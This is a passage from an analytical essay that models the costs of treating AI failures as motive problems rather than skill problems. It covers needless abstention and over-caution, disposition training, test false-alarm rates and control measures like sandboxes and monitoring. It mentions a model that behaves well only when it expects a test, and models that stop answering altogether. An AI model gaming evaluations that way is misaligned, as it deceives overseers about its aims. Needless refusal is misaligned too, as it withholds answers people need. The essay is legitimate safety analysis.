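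The cost model can be applied without settling this dispute, because the evidence for expensive aims is quite good even if the evidence for catastrophic ones is weak. A threshold of 1% requires only that mistaking a wrong motive for a lack of skill costs 99 times as much as the opposite error. If needless abstention costs a company's customers $10,000 before someone corrects it, a missed motive problem that leads to a $1 million security breach costs 100 times as much.

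### Does over-caution become cheaper?

If b falls as systems improve, the case for disposition training becomes stronger even if a stays the same. There is some reason to expect b to fall, since a more capable model has fewer skill problems on any given task, and so fewer to misdiagnose. The wrong remedy may also do it less harm. At the highest reward for abstaining, the smaller of the two models that Jha and colleagues trained stopped answering altogether, while the larger one did not. In the theory of Che and colleagues, a model that gets enough of its training questions right does not end up abstaining on every question.

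But the two models came from different companies, so size may not explain the difference. And if a stronger model trains on questions that are harder in proportion to its ability, it may be right no more often than a weak one, and would then run the same risk of ceasing to answer.

Indiscriminate caution can do more harm as a model becomes more accurate, because a model that is usually right withholds more right answers for each wrong one it avoids. The model can offset this only by getting better at choosing which questions to decline, and abstention training does not always teach that.

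Each lost answer also becomes more valuable as models improve. A user can often find a better source when a weak model declines a question, but there may be none when a strong model declines, especially for people who can't afford an expert. If a model could have found the flaw in a bridge design or a treatment for a rare disease, needless abstention does far more harm than failing to answer a trivia question.

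Slowing training to address a suspected wrong aim can also sacrifice more as systems grow more capable. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. If the cause is a wrong aim that this training strengthens, the delay is worthwhile. If the cause is only a lack of skill, the companies are delaying training that might fix it, and they lose more when that training would have produced something more valuable.

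So b probably falls for familiar tasks where users have alternatives and the developer monitors coverage, but it probably doesn't fall, and may well rise, for work at the edge of a model's ability that nobody else can do. The experiments on abstention used small models and mostly factual questions, so they can't show how large b will become for such work.

### Why a large cost does not settle the diagnosis

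Even if Bostrom's argument is convincing, the cost model doesn't support treating every failure as a motive problem. Even when the threshold is low, the probability of a motive problem can fall below it. Suppose a system has failed 10,000 times, and 50 of those failures (0.5%) are motive problems. With a = 99 and b = 1, treating them all as skill problems costs 50 × 99 = 4,950. Treating them all as motive problems costs 9,950, about twice as much.

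Testing each failure is far better than either. A test that is right 90% of the time misses 5 motive problems, at a cost of 495, and raises 995 false alarms, at a cost of 995, for a total of 1,490. But only 45 of the 1,040 failures it flags are real motive problems, so about 96% of its alarms are false. Investigators who act on every alarm will do a lot of needless retraining, and those who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real one. A second, independent test on the flagged cases would help with both problems.

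The calculation also assumes that each needless round of disposition training does the same amount of harm. Later rounds probably do more harm than the first, because they remove more right answers for each wrong one.

A very large value of a can also distort the decision. As a approaches infinity, the threshold approaches zero, and under the formula any failure with the slightest chance of a bad motive would warrant disposition training, even a spelling checker's. The mistake is to base a on the harm that some future AI system might do. A small trivia model that guesses wrongly cannot cause a catastrophe, whatever its aim. The estimate should cover the harm that the system being assessed could do, and the harm its successors could do if they inherited the problem.

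Disposition training may also fail to repair a real motive problem. If it works only one time in ten, it saves 0.1a on average, and the threshold becomes b/(0.1a + b). With a = 99 and b = 1, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. A failed attempt can also do harm that the formula leaves out, if the model learns to behave well only when it expects a test and the developer takes the better scores as proof that its aim has changed.

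Developers can also limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis before they know the cause. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extra spending on control, meaning security measures that limit what an AI agent can do whatever its aim, will probably prevent more incidents than extra spending on alignment. They believe known control methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

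A sandbox limits the harm from each failure, monitoring shortens the time before someone notices, and backups make more of the damage reversible. If these measures cut a from 99 to 9, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. Adding capability is then again the better choice for a failure with a 5% chance of being a motive problem, but only while the sandbox can contain the more capable system.
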